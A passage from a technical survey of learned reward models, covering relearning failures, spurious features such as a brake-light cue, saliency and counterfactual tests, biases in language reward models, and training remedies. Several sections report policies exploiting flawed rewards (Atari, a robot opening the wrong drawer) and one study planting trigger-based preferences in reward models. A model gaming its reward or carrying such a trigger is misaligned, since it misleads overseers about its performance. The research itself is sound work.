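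When a reward model and a policy train together, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, the policy may behave well even if a new policy could not learn to do so from the final reward model alone. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing finished reward models and training new policies on them from scratch. They call the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner. A relearning failure occurs when the relearner earns little true reward.

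McKinney and colleagues' main experiment used HalfCheetah and simulated Bradley–Terry labels. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. They varied how much the sampler trained between rounds, from one million steps in total to eight million. At each setting they trained ten reward models and five relearners per model. With the same number of comparisons, more sampler training produced better samplers but worse relearners. Someone who judged the reward models by their samplers' performance would have chosen the worst ones for training a new policy.

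McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips are responsible. A sampler that practises a lot between rounds soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. The reward model is then trained on few comparisons that show how bad running turns into good running, so it gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out running badly. In Tien and colleagues' study, the labeller who skipped pairs of bad trajectories left a similar gap in the data, and the resulting policies also did badly.

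In a second experiment, an agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer room, and the network sometimes gave squares in it a very high reward by accident. Over 20 runs, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

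Averaging the rewards of five networks removed these failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. If the five networks' errors on an unvisited square were independent, averaging would reduce their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, making an accidental reward less likely to exceed the real one. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so their scores did not reveal the difference.

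Relearning does not always fail. In a smaller, 10-by-10 grid, training the sampler for longer did not noticeably harm the relearners, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that what helped there may not help at a larger scale.

However, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had already found evidence in harder tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), they froze successful reward models for nine Atari games and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed. This exploitation persisted only when the reward models were frozen. When feedback continued, annotators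 could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. Tien and colleagues' experiment with fresh comparisons was less encouraging, but the reason is unclear because the two studies used different tasks, algorithms and amounts of feedback.

Rewards inferred from demonstrations can fail in the same way. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found that new policies trained on such rewards did poorly for four simulated robots, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Their starting method adjusts the reward against the current policy, so the final reward may no longer be useful for training a new one. Results improved when they kept data from all past policies, restarted the policy at random moments and averaged several reward models. These changes expose the rewards to more kinds of behaviour, which fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation.

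Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later got better results in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They began with flawed hand-written rewards, learned corrections from comparisons, and then trained new policies on the repaired rewards with three random seeds. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of motorway traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic policy. Training for longer than during the repair maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually made the policy worse in the insulin task. They therefore advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair process used.

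This check does not contradict the HalfCheetah result. It varied how long the new policies trained, whereas McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler had trained. The repaired rewards also started from a formula that already contained part of the designer's intention, so less had to be learned from the comparisons.

### Simulated labels and small networks

Simulated labels make these failures easier to interpret. The labels in Tien and colleagues' main experiment contained no errors, so labelling mistakes cannot explain the bad rewards. Because the program knew the true reward, the researchers could prove that each policy was bad. But we cannot tell from these experiments how often the same failures would occur with human comparisons. Where the researchers did simulate mistakes, the mistakes were simple, and no simulated labeller favoured an irrelevant feature, whereas a person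 might favour a glowing brake indicator.

Ibarz and colleagues found that human and simulated labels gave similar results in most games. Human labels were better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People sometimes preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Experiments with perfect simulated labels may therefore understate the problem.

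The results may also not extend to larger models. Tien and colleagues' reward models were small networks that started from random weights and received at most a few dozen measurements, so they had no prior knowledge that spinning is different from reaching. A large model that has already learned from many videos of robots might not make such crude errors.

Recent experiments with large models found subtler errors. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a pretrained model that scores video of a robot against a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and one possible failure was to open the upper drawer instead. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85.0 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 53.9 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

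This weakness had little effect on the overall figure because wrong-drawer failures made up only 17 per cent of all failures. Successes outscored the remaining failures about 91 per cent of the time, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 gives the overall 0.850. Training makes behaviour more common if it scores above the policy's average. The average over all attempts was 0.32, while successes had a mean score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so training encouraged both.

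Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each kind of reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent before training to 24.2 per cent with Robometer and 10.0 per cent with the completion record. Unlike Tien and colleagues' policies, the policies trained with Robometer became better at the task overall, so an engineer who looked only at the success rate would have missed the problem.

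Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, trained policies on a real robot and found a failure much closer to the brake indicator. The robot had to stack some cups in a scene that already contained stacked cups. Robometer put progress at about 50 per cent before the robot had moved anything. After the policy was trained on this reward, its success rate fell from 45 to 5 per cent, measured over 20 trials, even though a person had also marked each training attempt as a success or a failure.

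They also tested whether a reward model's performance on 250 recorded attempts, graded by people, could predict the results of training. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the trained policy's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward model ranked the attempts and 0.24 with how well it recognised successes. With so few combinations, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The test did identify the faulty cup-stacking reward, which scored badly on both measures, but it did not reliably show which of the other rewards would train the better policy.

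## Finding out which features a reward model uses

Accuracy on held-out data cannot show whether a reward model relies on the road or on the indicator light, because the held-out recordings come from the same kind of driving as the training data. Suppose the reward for braking is again a weighted sum of hazard and light, each 0 or 1. Three reward models put their weight on the hazard alone, on the light alone, or equally on both:

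| Pedestrian ahead | Light | Hazard only (2, 0) | Light only (0, 2) | Both (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Off | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No | On | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Almost all cases in ordinary recordings fall in the first two rows, where the models agree. If one test comparison in 200 depends on the last two rows, a model that gets all of those wrong loses half a percentage point of accuracy. That is about the sampling error for a model that scores 95 per cent on 2,000 comparisons.

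Researchers have looked for ways to inspect the reward model itself, rather than train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, argue that training a policy can take a great deal of computation, and that a bad result may come from either the reward or the policy training. Michaud and colleagues add that a goal can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict which turns a friend will take to the airport, but can predict that the friend will get there.

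### Saliency, occlusion and counterfactual inputs

Gradient saliency measures how much the reward would change if each input changed very slightly. For an image, this gives a map that is bright at the pixels the reward is sensitive to. In the weighted sum above, the derivative with respect to the light is the light's weight, so the map would show exactly how strongly the reward wrongly depends on the light.

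In a neural network, the derivative describes only small changes to the image at hand. Suppose a network computes the reward for braking as

1 / (1 + exp(−20(l − 0.5))),

where l is the brightness of the indicator, from 0 to 1. The reward is almost 1 with the light on and almost 0 with it off. But when the light is fully on, the derivative is only 0.0009, because dimming the light slightly makes hardly any difference. The map would be dark at the indicator even though the reward depends on nothing else.

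To make an occlusion map, a program blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. Blurring hides where an object is and, if the input consists of several successive frames, how it is moving. If a reward model relies only on the brake indicator, blurring the lit indicator would lower the reward. But the method can miss a model's reliance on the indicator if the model rewards braking whenever it detects either a pedestrian or a lit indicator. When both are visible, blurring one leaves the reward unchanged.

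A counterfactual input is an example constructed to test a particular hypothesis. For the car, an engineer could paint the light out of a picture of a pedestrian, or paint it into a picture of an empty road. The three models would give different answers in these two cases, which are the last two rows of the table. But somebody has to suspect the light first. Michaud and colleagues therefore used saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them.

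### A reward for not seeing the goal

The first experiment used the grid world mentioned earlier, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block and 0 otherwise. The block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. A network learned to predict the true reward directly from greyscale images of the grid before and after each move by an expert policy. This should be easier than learning from human choices, which are noisy and often biased.

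The correct rule needs both images, since the first shows where the block is and the second shows whether the agent is covering it. But the gradient was far larger for the second image than for the first. This led Michaud and colleagues to suspect the rule described earlier, which gives a high reward whenever the second image shows no goal block. Hand-made images separated it from the correct rule:

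| Image after the move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent covers one of two blocks | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent covers one of many blocks | 1 | Negative |

In the environment with a block in both corners, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly negative when it had not, instead of the correct 1 and 0. This reward still trained a good policy, even though the saliency map and the counterfactual images had correctly identified a spurious rule and the new environment had broken the correlation behind it.

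### Different rewards, same behaviour

A policy depends on how the rewards for different outcomes compare, not on the exact numbers. If the slightly negative reward was −0.1, adding 0.1 to every reward and then multiplying by 10 turns −0.1 and 0 into 0 and 1, which is the true reward. Multiplying by a positive number scales every policy's total equally, and if all episodes have the same length, adding a constant raises every total by the same amount. If reaching a block ends the episode, a small penalty on every other step still gives the agent a reason to get there quickly.

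Potential shaping also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted terms that it adds to the reward are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence.

A saliency map cannot distinguish this kind of harmless change from a dangerous one. The brake-light shaping described earlier lowers the reward by 1 whenever the light is on at the start of a step, so a map of gradient magnitudes would show the light with a strength of 1. A bonus of 1 for braking while the light is on would give the light the same strength during braking, but in the earlier example such a bonus kept the car braking forever after its first hazard. Small changes can matter too, since swapping the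 rewards of the best and second-best states changes the policy's target even though it may barely alter any number.

The environment can also affect whether a wrong reward is harmless. With two goal blocks, the agent could reduce the number of visible blocks only by covering one, which was its task. With the block-removing object that Michaud and colleagues imagined, the learned reward would stay close to 1 while the true reward stayed at 0, and no rescaling or shaping could make the two equivalent.

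### The score display in Atari games

Michaud and colleagues also trained reward models for two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. Each network received the four latest frames and learned to output 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. According to the occlusion maps, the Breakout model relied mostly on the ball and the Seaquest model on the score display.

The difference comes from when the display updates. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step after the reward, too late to help predict it. In Seaquest, it changes in the same step, so the network only has to detect that the digits have changed, not read them. The Seaquest display resembles the brake indicator because it accompanies the event that matters but isn't the reason for the reward. However, the score changes only when the player earns points, whereas a car can switch on its brake light at any time.

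When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier, as the maps had suggested. They then trained policies for ten million steps, with these returns in the true game score:

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
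| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Without the display, the policy trained on the learned reward lost 24 per cent of its return in Seaquest and 37 per cent in Breakout. If noisier predictions meant worse training, the larger loss should have been in Seaquest. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so the reward models cannot be the only cause. The paper does not report the spread between runs, and the differences between the games may be partly chance. The noisy Seaquest reward was clearly good enough for a policy to learn something from it.

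Saliency thus predicted which changes to the screen would alter the reward model's output, but not how much they would harm the policy. It can raise false alarms and miss real faults. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give engineers "a false sense of security". They also advise removing score displays when testing reward learning on Atari games, because a display can make the task far easier than predicting reward in real life.

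### Simplifying a reward before inspecting it

Jenner and Gleave tried to reduce the false alarms by removing harmless shaping first. Their program searches for the potential Φ that makes the average of

|r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)|

as small as possible, then displays the adjusted reward. Other versions of the objective favour rewards that change smoothly over time. In the shaped brake-light reward, setting Φ to −1 when the light is on removes the light from the reward completely. A bonus for braking while the light is on would survive, since no potential can cancel a bonus whose total depends on what the policy does.

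Jenner and Gleave disguised simple rewards in 10-by-10 grid worlds by adding shaping, for example with the distance to the goal as the potential. Their program recovered rewards close to the originals. But when they applied it to rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons, the results were still noisy and hard to read, so these learned rewards were not just shaped versions of the true one. The remaining noise doesn't show what a policy would do. Shaping can also make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so in practice, training on two rewards that are equivalent in theory may produce different policies.

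### Rewriting answers to test language reward models

Researchers can make counterfactual inputs for a language model's reward model by asking another language model to change one feature of an answer. Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers in a dataset would confound the effect of length with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Rewriting the answers reduces this confounding but introduces some of its own, because the rewriter also makes changes it wasn't asked to make.

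In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the initial vowel, which should not matter, affected a reward model's scores. One misspelt review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the reward to −5.6. The initial vowel therefore seemed to lower the reward by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect, zero, because both have corrected spelling.

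This double rewrite gives the right effect, averaged over many answers, if the rewriter's side effects are similar in both directions and affect the reward additively. When Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than the naive comparison suggested, so some of the apparent bias towards long answers came from how people had measured it.

Testing a feature by rewriting answers requires choosing the feature first. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose features from answers and their rewards. Other models rewrote answers with and without each feature. Their program kept features that increased the reward but made answers worse according to a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then generated variations of the most promising ones. They applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, which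 led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 were statistically significant on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

One of the ten was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about political opinions. In a follow-up test on questions about made-up events, adding invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52, although the judge preferred those answers only 15.6 per cent of the time. Some preferences depended on the topic. Formatting an answer as a list changed the reward by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts but by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides, so an average over all prompts can hide a strong preference on one kind of prompt.

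A plausible explanation of a reward can easily be wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models which behaviour had earned one answer a higher reward than another. The researchers then added that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the reward model. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests reached 38 to 48 per cent. The one that reached 48 per cent predicted the reward model's preferences with 92 per cent accuracy. An explanation can thus help predict a preference without naming its cause, just as a brake light predicts braking without causing it.

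### Looking at internal features

Other researchers examine the calculations inside the network. The output layer of a typical language reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers, h, that represent the answer. In many models, h is the sum of contributions from each layer, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each layer's components add to the final reward.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether the components that add most to the reward also affect it most when replaced. For each component in two reward models, Nadaf replaced its activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measured the change in reward. The two rankings of components did not match, with average correlations of −0.26 and −0.03, though there were only three pairs of answers per model. In one pair, a component in the last layer added the most to the reward, 5.60, but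 replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing a component in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31. Later layers all depend on the early ones, and other routes through the network can make up for the loss of a late component. Finding which component adds a brake-light signal to the reward would therefore not show how removing that signal changes the reward.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested removal directly. To find a direction for uncertainty, they took the average h for answers that began "I'm not entirely sure", subtracted the average for the same answers without that phrase, and scaled the difference to length 1. Calling this direction p, they replaced h with

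h − (p·h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. Across five reward models, accuracy had dropped by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Removing the direction significantly reduced this penalty, and the same method worked for length and for the position of an answer. It was much less effective for agreement with the user and for the writing style of particular language models, which a single direction does not seem to capture.

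### From the reward model to the policy

These tests can show that a feature causes a higher reward, but a policy may still not learn to produce that feature. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the biases they found involve text very unlike what a language model normally writes, such as triple spaces. A policy that never writes triple spaces during training is never rewarded for them, so it cannot learn to use them to raise its reward.

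A reward model's strong preference may have only a weak effect on the policy trained with it. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers trained reward models to favour a certain kind of response when a document contained a trigger. The trigger raised the reward for that response by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the corresponding signals in the trained policies were only about 0.08 and 0.12. The paper suggests that the penalty for moving away from the original model accounts for much of the difference. The ratio would probably change with a different penalty or reward. In the braking example, a bonus had no effect below a threshold and a drastic effect above it.

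In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons in reward models whose activity tracked five features of an answer, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. They fixed those neurons, less than 2 per cent of the total, at their median values. They then used the reward models to choose the better and worse answers for training two language models. Training with one unedited reward model made the language model Gemma's answers 16 per cent longer, and the edit reduced this only to 14 per cent. With the other reward model, the edit made almost no difference to length. The edits still raised the trained models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo in three of four cases. Accuracy was again a poor guide to policy quality, since a much larger reward model had the highest accuracy on both reward-model benchmarks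 but often produced worse policies than the small edited ones.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that had a clearer effect on behaviour. The program learns internal features for attributes such as length and confidence, finds which ones most influence the rewards on a new dataset, and reduces their weight in the final sum. This raised one reward model's accuracy on comparisons where style conflicted with quality from 20 to 56 per cent. Policies trained on the edited reward were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained on the original, and a separate language model rated the two sets of answers similar in quality.

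This is better evidence about behaviour than a saliency map, because the researchers changed what the reward model used and then observed the policy. But they still had to train the policy to see the effect. Nadaf proposes a stricter test, in which researchers leave one aspect of quality out of a reward model's evaluation, predict from the reward model alone that a policy will get worse in that respect, and then train the policy to check. Nadaf had not yet run that experiment.

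## Training methods that reduce reliance on spurious features

When the brake indicator and the hazard coincide in every recording, a reward based on either one fits equally well, and improving the fitting procedure cannot show which is right. Engineers need other information, which they can get by experimenting on the car, recording a wider range of cars and drivers, asking people for more than a preference, or having people judge how a badly trained policy drives in a simulator.

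### Testing candidate causes

To make cloned policies rely less on spurious features, De Haan and colleagues treated every subset of the inputs as a hypothesis about what the expert reacts to. Each subset corresponds to a possible causal graph, so n inputs give 2ⁿ graphs, or about a billion for n = 30. Training a separate policy for each would be impractical, so they trained one network for all of them. At each training step, they kept a random subset of the inputs, set the rest to zero and told the network which inputs they had kept. The trained network can then act on any subset.

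The program searches for the best subset of inputs by trial. In each episode, the network acts on one subset and the program records the total true reward. A linear regression across episodes with different subsets estimates how much each input adds to the total, and later episodes favour the inputs that seem to help. Suppose a car's total reward is 10 when its network uses only the hazard, 2 when it uses both the hazard and the light, and 0 otherwise. On average, including the hazard adds 6 and including the light subtracts 4, so the program keeps the hazard and drops the light. The program doesn't need to try every subset because the regression estimates only one weight per input, but this assumes that the inputs' effects roughly add up.

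In MountainCar and Hopper, where the misleading input was the expert's previous action, the search found the true causes. After tens of episodes, the policy scored nearly as well as one that never saw the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning needed about 1,500 episodes to reach that level on Hopper. For the Atari games, another network first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the policy found by the search matched one that received a compressed screen without the planted symbol. In Enduro, it closed part of the gap.

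If no score is available, the program can question the expert instead. It runs the network with random subsets, finds the situations where the resulting actions differ most, and asks what the expert would do there. For the car, these would include a pedestrian ahead with the light off. A small number of questions helped on MountainCar and Hopper, whereas DAgger needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores. But questions worked less well than trial runs and did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

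Both versions depend on each input representing one thing. When the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that every number mixed position, speed and previous action, the score after 30 trial episodes fell from −137 to −145, and the score after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165. A car's camera supplies pixels, so engineers would first need a representation that keeps the indicator light and the pedestrian in separate numbers.

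The search is harder to use with a learned reward because it needs the total true reward of each run, and engineers who could measure that would have little need to learn a reward. People could rate whole drives instead. Engineers could also intervene on the data, for example by switching the indicator on and off at random in video clips before anyone compares them. In the noisy-camera example, the light would then carry no information about the hazard, and the best fit would give it no weight. In an ordinary car, where the light was the better sensor, the reward model would lose useful information.

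### Learning from drivers and cars that differ

Engineers may not need to stage an experiment if their demonstrations already come from varied sources. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) address a problem with pooling such data. Inverse reinforcement learning usually puts all demonstrations into one dataset and labels every step as expert behaviour. Experts with different tastes visit different places, so the learned reward can favour places that one of them just happened to like. For example, if the most careful driver in a dataset usually takes the coast road, the learned reward may be higher when the sea is in view.

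One method keeps demonstrations from different sources separate. It assumes that differences between near-optimal experts act like interventions on the process that produces the trajectories. If so, a feature that causes good behaviour should have the same relation to it in every source, while a feature that is only correlated with it may not. The method therefore adds a training term that favours features for which the probability that a step is expert-level is the same in every source.

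The method can use sources whose experts act under different dynamics, start from different situations or have somewhat different preferences. Ovinnikov and colleagues concentrate on preferences. They argue that a simpler approach, minimising the error on whichever source the reward fits worst, can make the reward depend too heavily on one source's peculiarities, even if these have nothing to do with the task.

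In small environments, the learned rewards were inspected to check that they stayed the same across experts. In larger, continuous environments, the dynamics were changed and new policies were trained on the learned rewards. Policies performed better when trained on rewards learned with the extra term than on rewards learned without it.

Adding drivers with different preferences would not reveal that the brake light is a spurious feature. Cautious and hasty drivers both brake in nearly all the frames in which the light is on, because their cars have the same wiring, so the light seems to predict braking as reliably as a pedestrian does. A few cars with bulbs that are broken or rigged to stay lit would break this correlation, so they would be more useful than a thousand extra drivers, provided that each demonstration is labeled with the car it came from.

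### Adding pairs that are equally good

For rewards learned from comparisons, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ in a spurious feature. A program randomly labels one option in each pair as preferred, and training then proceeds as usual.

Randomly labelled comparisons can train a reward model to ignore the brake indicator. Suppose two clips show the same drive, one with the indicator lit, and the model scores the lit clip 2 points higher. The training penalty is 0.13 if the random label marks the lit clip as better and 2.13 if it marks the other, or 1.13 on average. If the two scores were equal, the penalty would be 0.69 whatever the label. Training therefore pushes the scores together until they are equal. Because the driving is the same in both clips, these comparisons put no direct pressure on the weights of causal features.

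Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data. Let λ₀ be the average squared difference in the spurious feature between the two options in an ordinary comparison, and σ² the same average for ties. If there are several spurious features, the formula assumes that they vary equally and independently. For small margins, adding ties multiplies the size of the spurious weight by at most

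αλ₀ / [αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²].

If ties make up 30 per cent of the data and differ in the spurious feature as much as ordinary pairs do, the factor is 0.7. If their average squared difference in that feature is five times that of ordinary pairs, the factor is 0.32. In an earlier example, the causal feature and the light each had a weight of 0.133. Adding these high-contrast ties, again at 30 per cent, would reduce the light's weight to 0.035 and raise the causal weight to 0.183, close to the 0.2 it would have without the light as an input.

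Moya and colleagues tested ties on the earlier hotel task, in which irrelevant attributes tracked quality during training. They added near-ties, pairs of hotels with nearly equal quality, as 30 per cent of the training data. In the high-contrast ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best values on the irrelevant attributes and the other had the worst. In the low-contrast ties, the irrelevant attributes still tracked quality.

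| Training data | Accuracy with correlation as in training (%) | Accuracy with correlation removed (%) | Accuracy with correlation reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| Plus high-contrast ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |
| Plus low-contrast ties | 91.20 | 81.85 | 76.90 |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so the extra data alone cannot explain why training on high-contrast ties worked almost 10 points better when the correlation was reversed. In a separate test that varied the share of ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64.1 per cent with no ties to 86.4 per cent when half the data were ties, and the first 10 per cent of ties produced about half of that gain. But the model probably still used the irrelevant attributes to some extent, because if it had ignored them, it should have done about equally well in all three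 tests.

Critics object that people can recognise a tie only if they can already judge true quality, which is what the reward model was meant to learn. The method's developers reply that ties are meant to reduce the weight that a spurious feature can gain even when every preference is correct, not to correct people's mistakes. If the best available judgement is slow and careful, ties based on it can reduce reliance on features that mislead quick judgement, but they cannot remove errors that remain in the careful judgement.

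Randomly labelling pairs that labellers call equal can preserve their bias. Suppose labellers value a lit brake indicator as much as a 0.41-point improvement in driving. They will call two clips equal when the driving in the unlit clip is 0.41 points better. Random labels on these pairs train the model to score both clips equally, so the light keeps its 0.41-point bonus. Editing the light in a copy of the same clip avoids this problem because nobody has to judge whether the driving is equally good, but engineers must already suspect the light to try this.

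Moya and colleagues suggest such edits when the spurious feature is known. When it isn't, they suggest rewriting answers in several plausible ways, such as changing their style or length. If engineers have no candidate features, they could build approximate ties from responses to different prompts, which may vary many spurious features at once. Constructing ties automatically remains an open problem.

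*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, covers how to choose ties from a large pool. Moya and colleagues show that a tie's effect on the weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the model's scores for the two options. For the same difference in features, a gap of 2 therefore has about 7.6 times the effect of a gap of 0.2, and a tie whose options the model already scores equally has no effect. In their simplest method, they train a model on the ordinary comparisons, use it to score the pool, and keep the ties with the largest gaps. They then train a new model on the ordinary comparisons and the selected ties.

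With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy was 92.1 per cent on a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, compared with 74.6 per cent with 500 ties picked at random. In a second task, the safer of two answers usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Selecting ties raised accuracy on this task from 59.3 to 68.4 per cent. Another method, which needs more computation because it uses gradients to estimate each tie's effect on spurious reliance, did about as well on the hotel task but less well on the emoji task.

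The researchers made these ties by replacing a hotel's irrelevant attributes with another hotel's, or by deleting the emojis, so they knew the spurious features in advance. For the car, engineers could edit the indicator in many clips and train on the pairs whose scores changed most. Selecting pairs this way would make better use of the edited clips, but the engineers would first have to identify the indicator as a spurious feature.

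### Asking people for their reasons

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, uses labellers' explanations of why they prefer one clip to another. In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. Each comparison gives the cube's larger size as the reason for the preference. Within each task, the larger cube always has the same colour during training, and the test swaps the colours.

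The method represents a clip as a list of numbers, φ, and uses a fixed language model to turn the reason into another list, ψ, of the same length. It then splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ)ψ, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

For example, if ψ points along the first of two coordinates, a clip at (5, 2) splits into the reason's part, (5, 0), and the remainder, (0, 2). Multiplying each part by the representation of the task description gives its share of the reward. During training, the reason's share alone has to predict which clip the person preferred, while the remainder has to give both clips nearly the same reward. Another term limits the size of the reason's share so that the remainder can still hold other information about the task.

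The table covers reward models trained on camera images and gives the percentage of comparisons they ranked correctly after the colours were swapped. The models in the second and third rows were trained on all four tasks together.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, no reasons | 16.7 | 61.0 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| All tasks, no reasons | 53.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 58.7 |
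| All tasks, with reasons | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

An accuracy of 5.3 per cent means the model almost always chose by colour. Training on several tasks corrected much of this reliance on colour, even without reasons. When the models received numerical measurements instead of images, reasons added little. Average accuracy on the four tasks was 87.8 per cent with reasons and 86.4 per cent without, but on the pulling task it was lower with reasons, at 86.0 per cent compared with 90.7.

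People may not want to explain every choice. In a test where only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy on the picking task with numerical inputs was 78.3 per cent, compared with 54.0 per cent for an ordinary model trained on that task alone without any reasons. Using 16 different wordings of the reason slightly improved accuracy on this task.

Hwang and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the part of the reward unrelated to the stated reason may differ between clips as long as the part tied to the reason differs more. This worked better when the clips varied in many ways and the reasons did too. In one such test, background colour was the spurious feature. After the backgrounds were swapped, the looser version ranked 79.3 per cent of comparisons correctly on one task and 90.0 per cent on the other, compared with 23.3 and 11.3 per cent for ordinary models trained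 on a single task.

In the brake-indicator example, a labeller might explain that the driver stopped for a pedestrian. The language model fixes only the direction that represents this reason, and training still determines which parts of the image move a clip along that direction. If the light always appears with the pedestrian, the network can use the light to produce the "pedestrian" number and satisfy every part of the training objective. In the cube tests, the reason was the same in all four tasks, but the larger cube was red in two and blue in the other two, so neither colour could reliably indicate size. The background test had the same kind of reversal between its two tasks. The reasons may therefore have worked largely by connecting tasks with opposite spurious correlations. A car would need similar data, such as clips that share a reason but come from vehicles whose indicators behave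 differently.

In these experiments, a program supplied the reasons instead of human labellers. In the cube tests, the stated reason was always the true one. In the background test, the program picked reasons at random, giving more weight to the parts of the true reward on which the preferred clip did best. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. A labeller who is reassured by a glowing brake indicator might sincerely give the pedestrian as the reason.

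### Separating the features inside the model

Some methods need no additional input from labellers and try to separate useful from spurious information within the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, from January 2026, presents one called CausalRM. It splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a part meant for causal features and a part meant for everything else, such as length or a flattering tone. It then computes the reward from the causal part only.

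Several training terms shape how the model splits its representation into causal and non-causal parts. A bottleneck penalty limits how much information the causal part can carry. An auxiliary network tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training adjusts that part to make the prediction fail. Another term requires the two parts together to reproduce the original representation, so the model cannot discard information.

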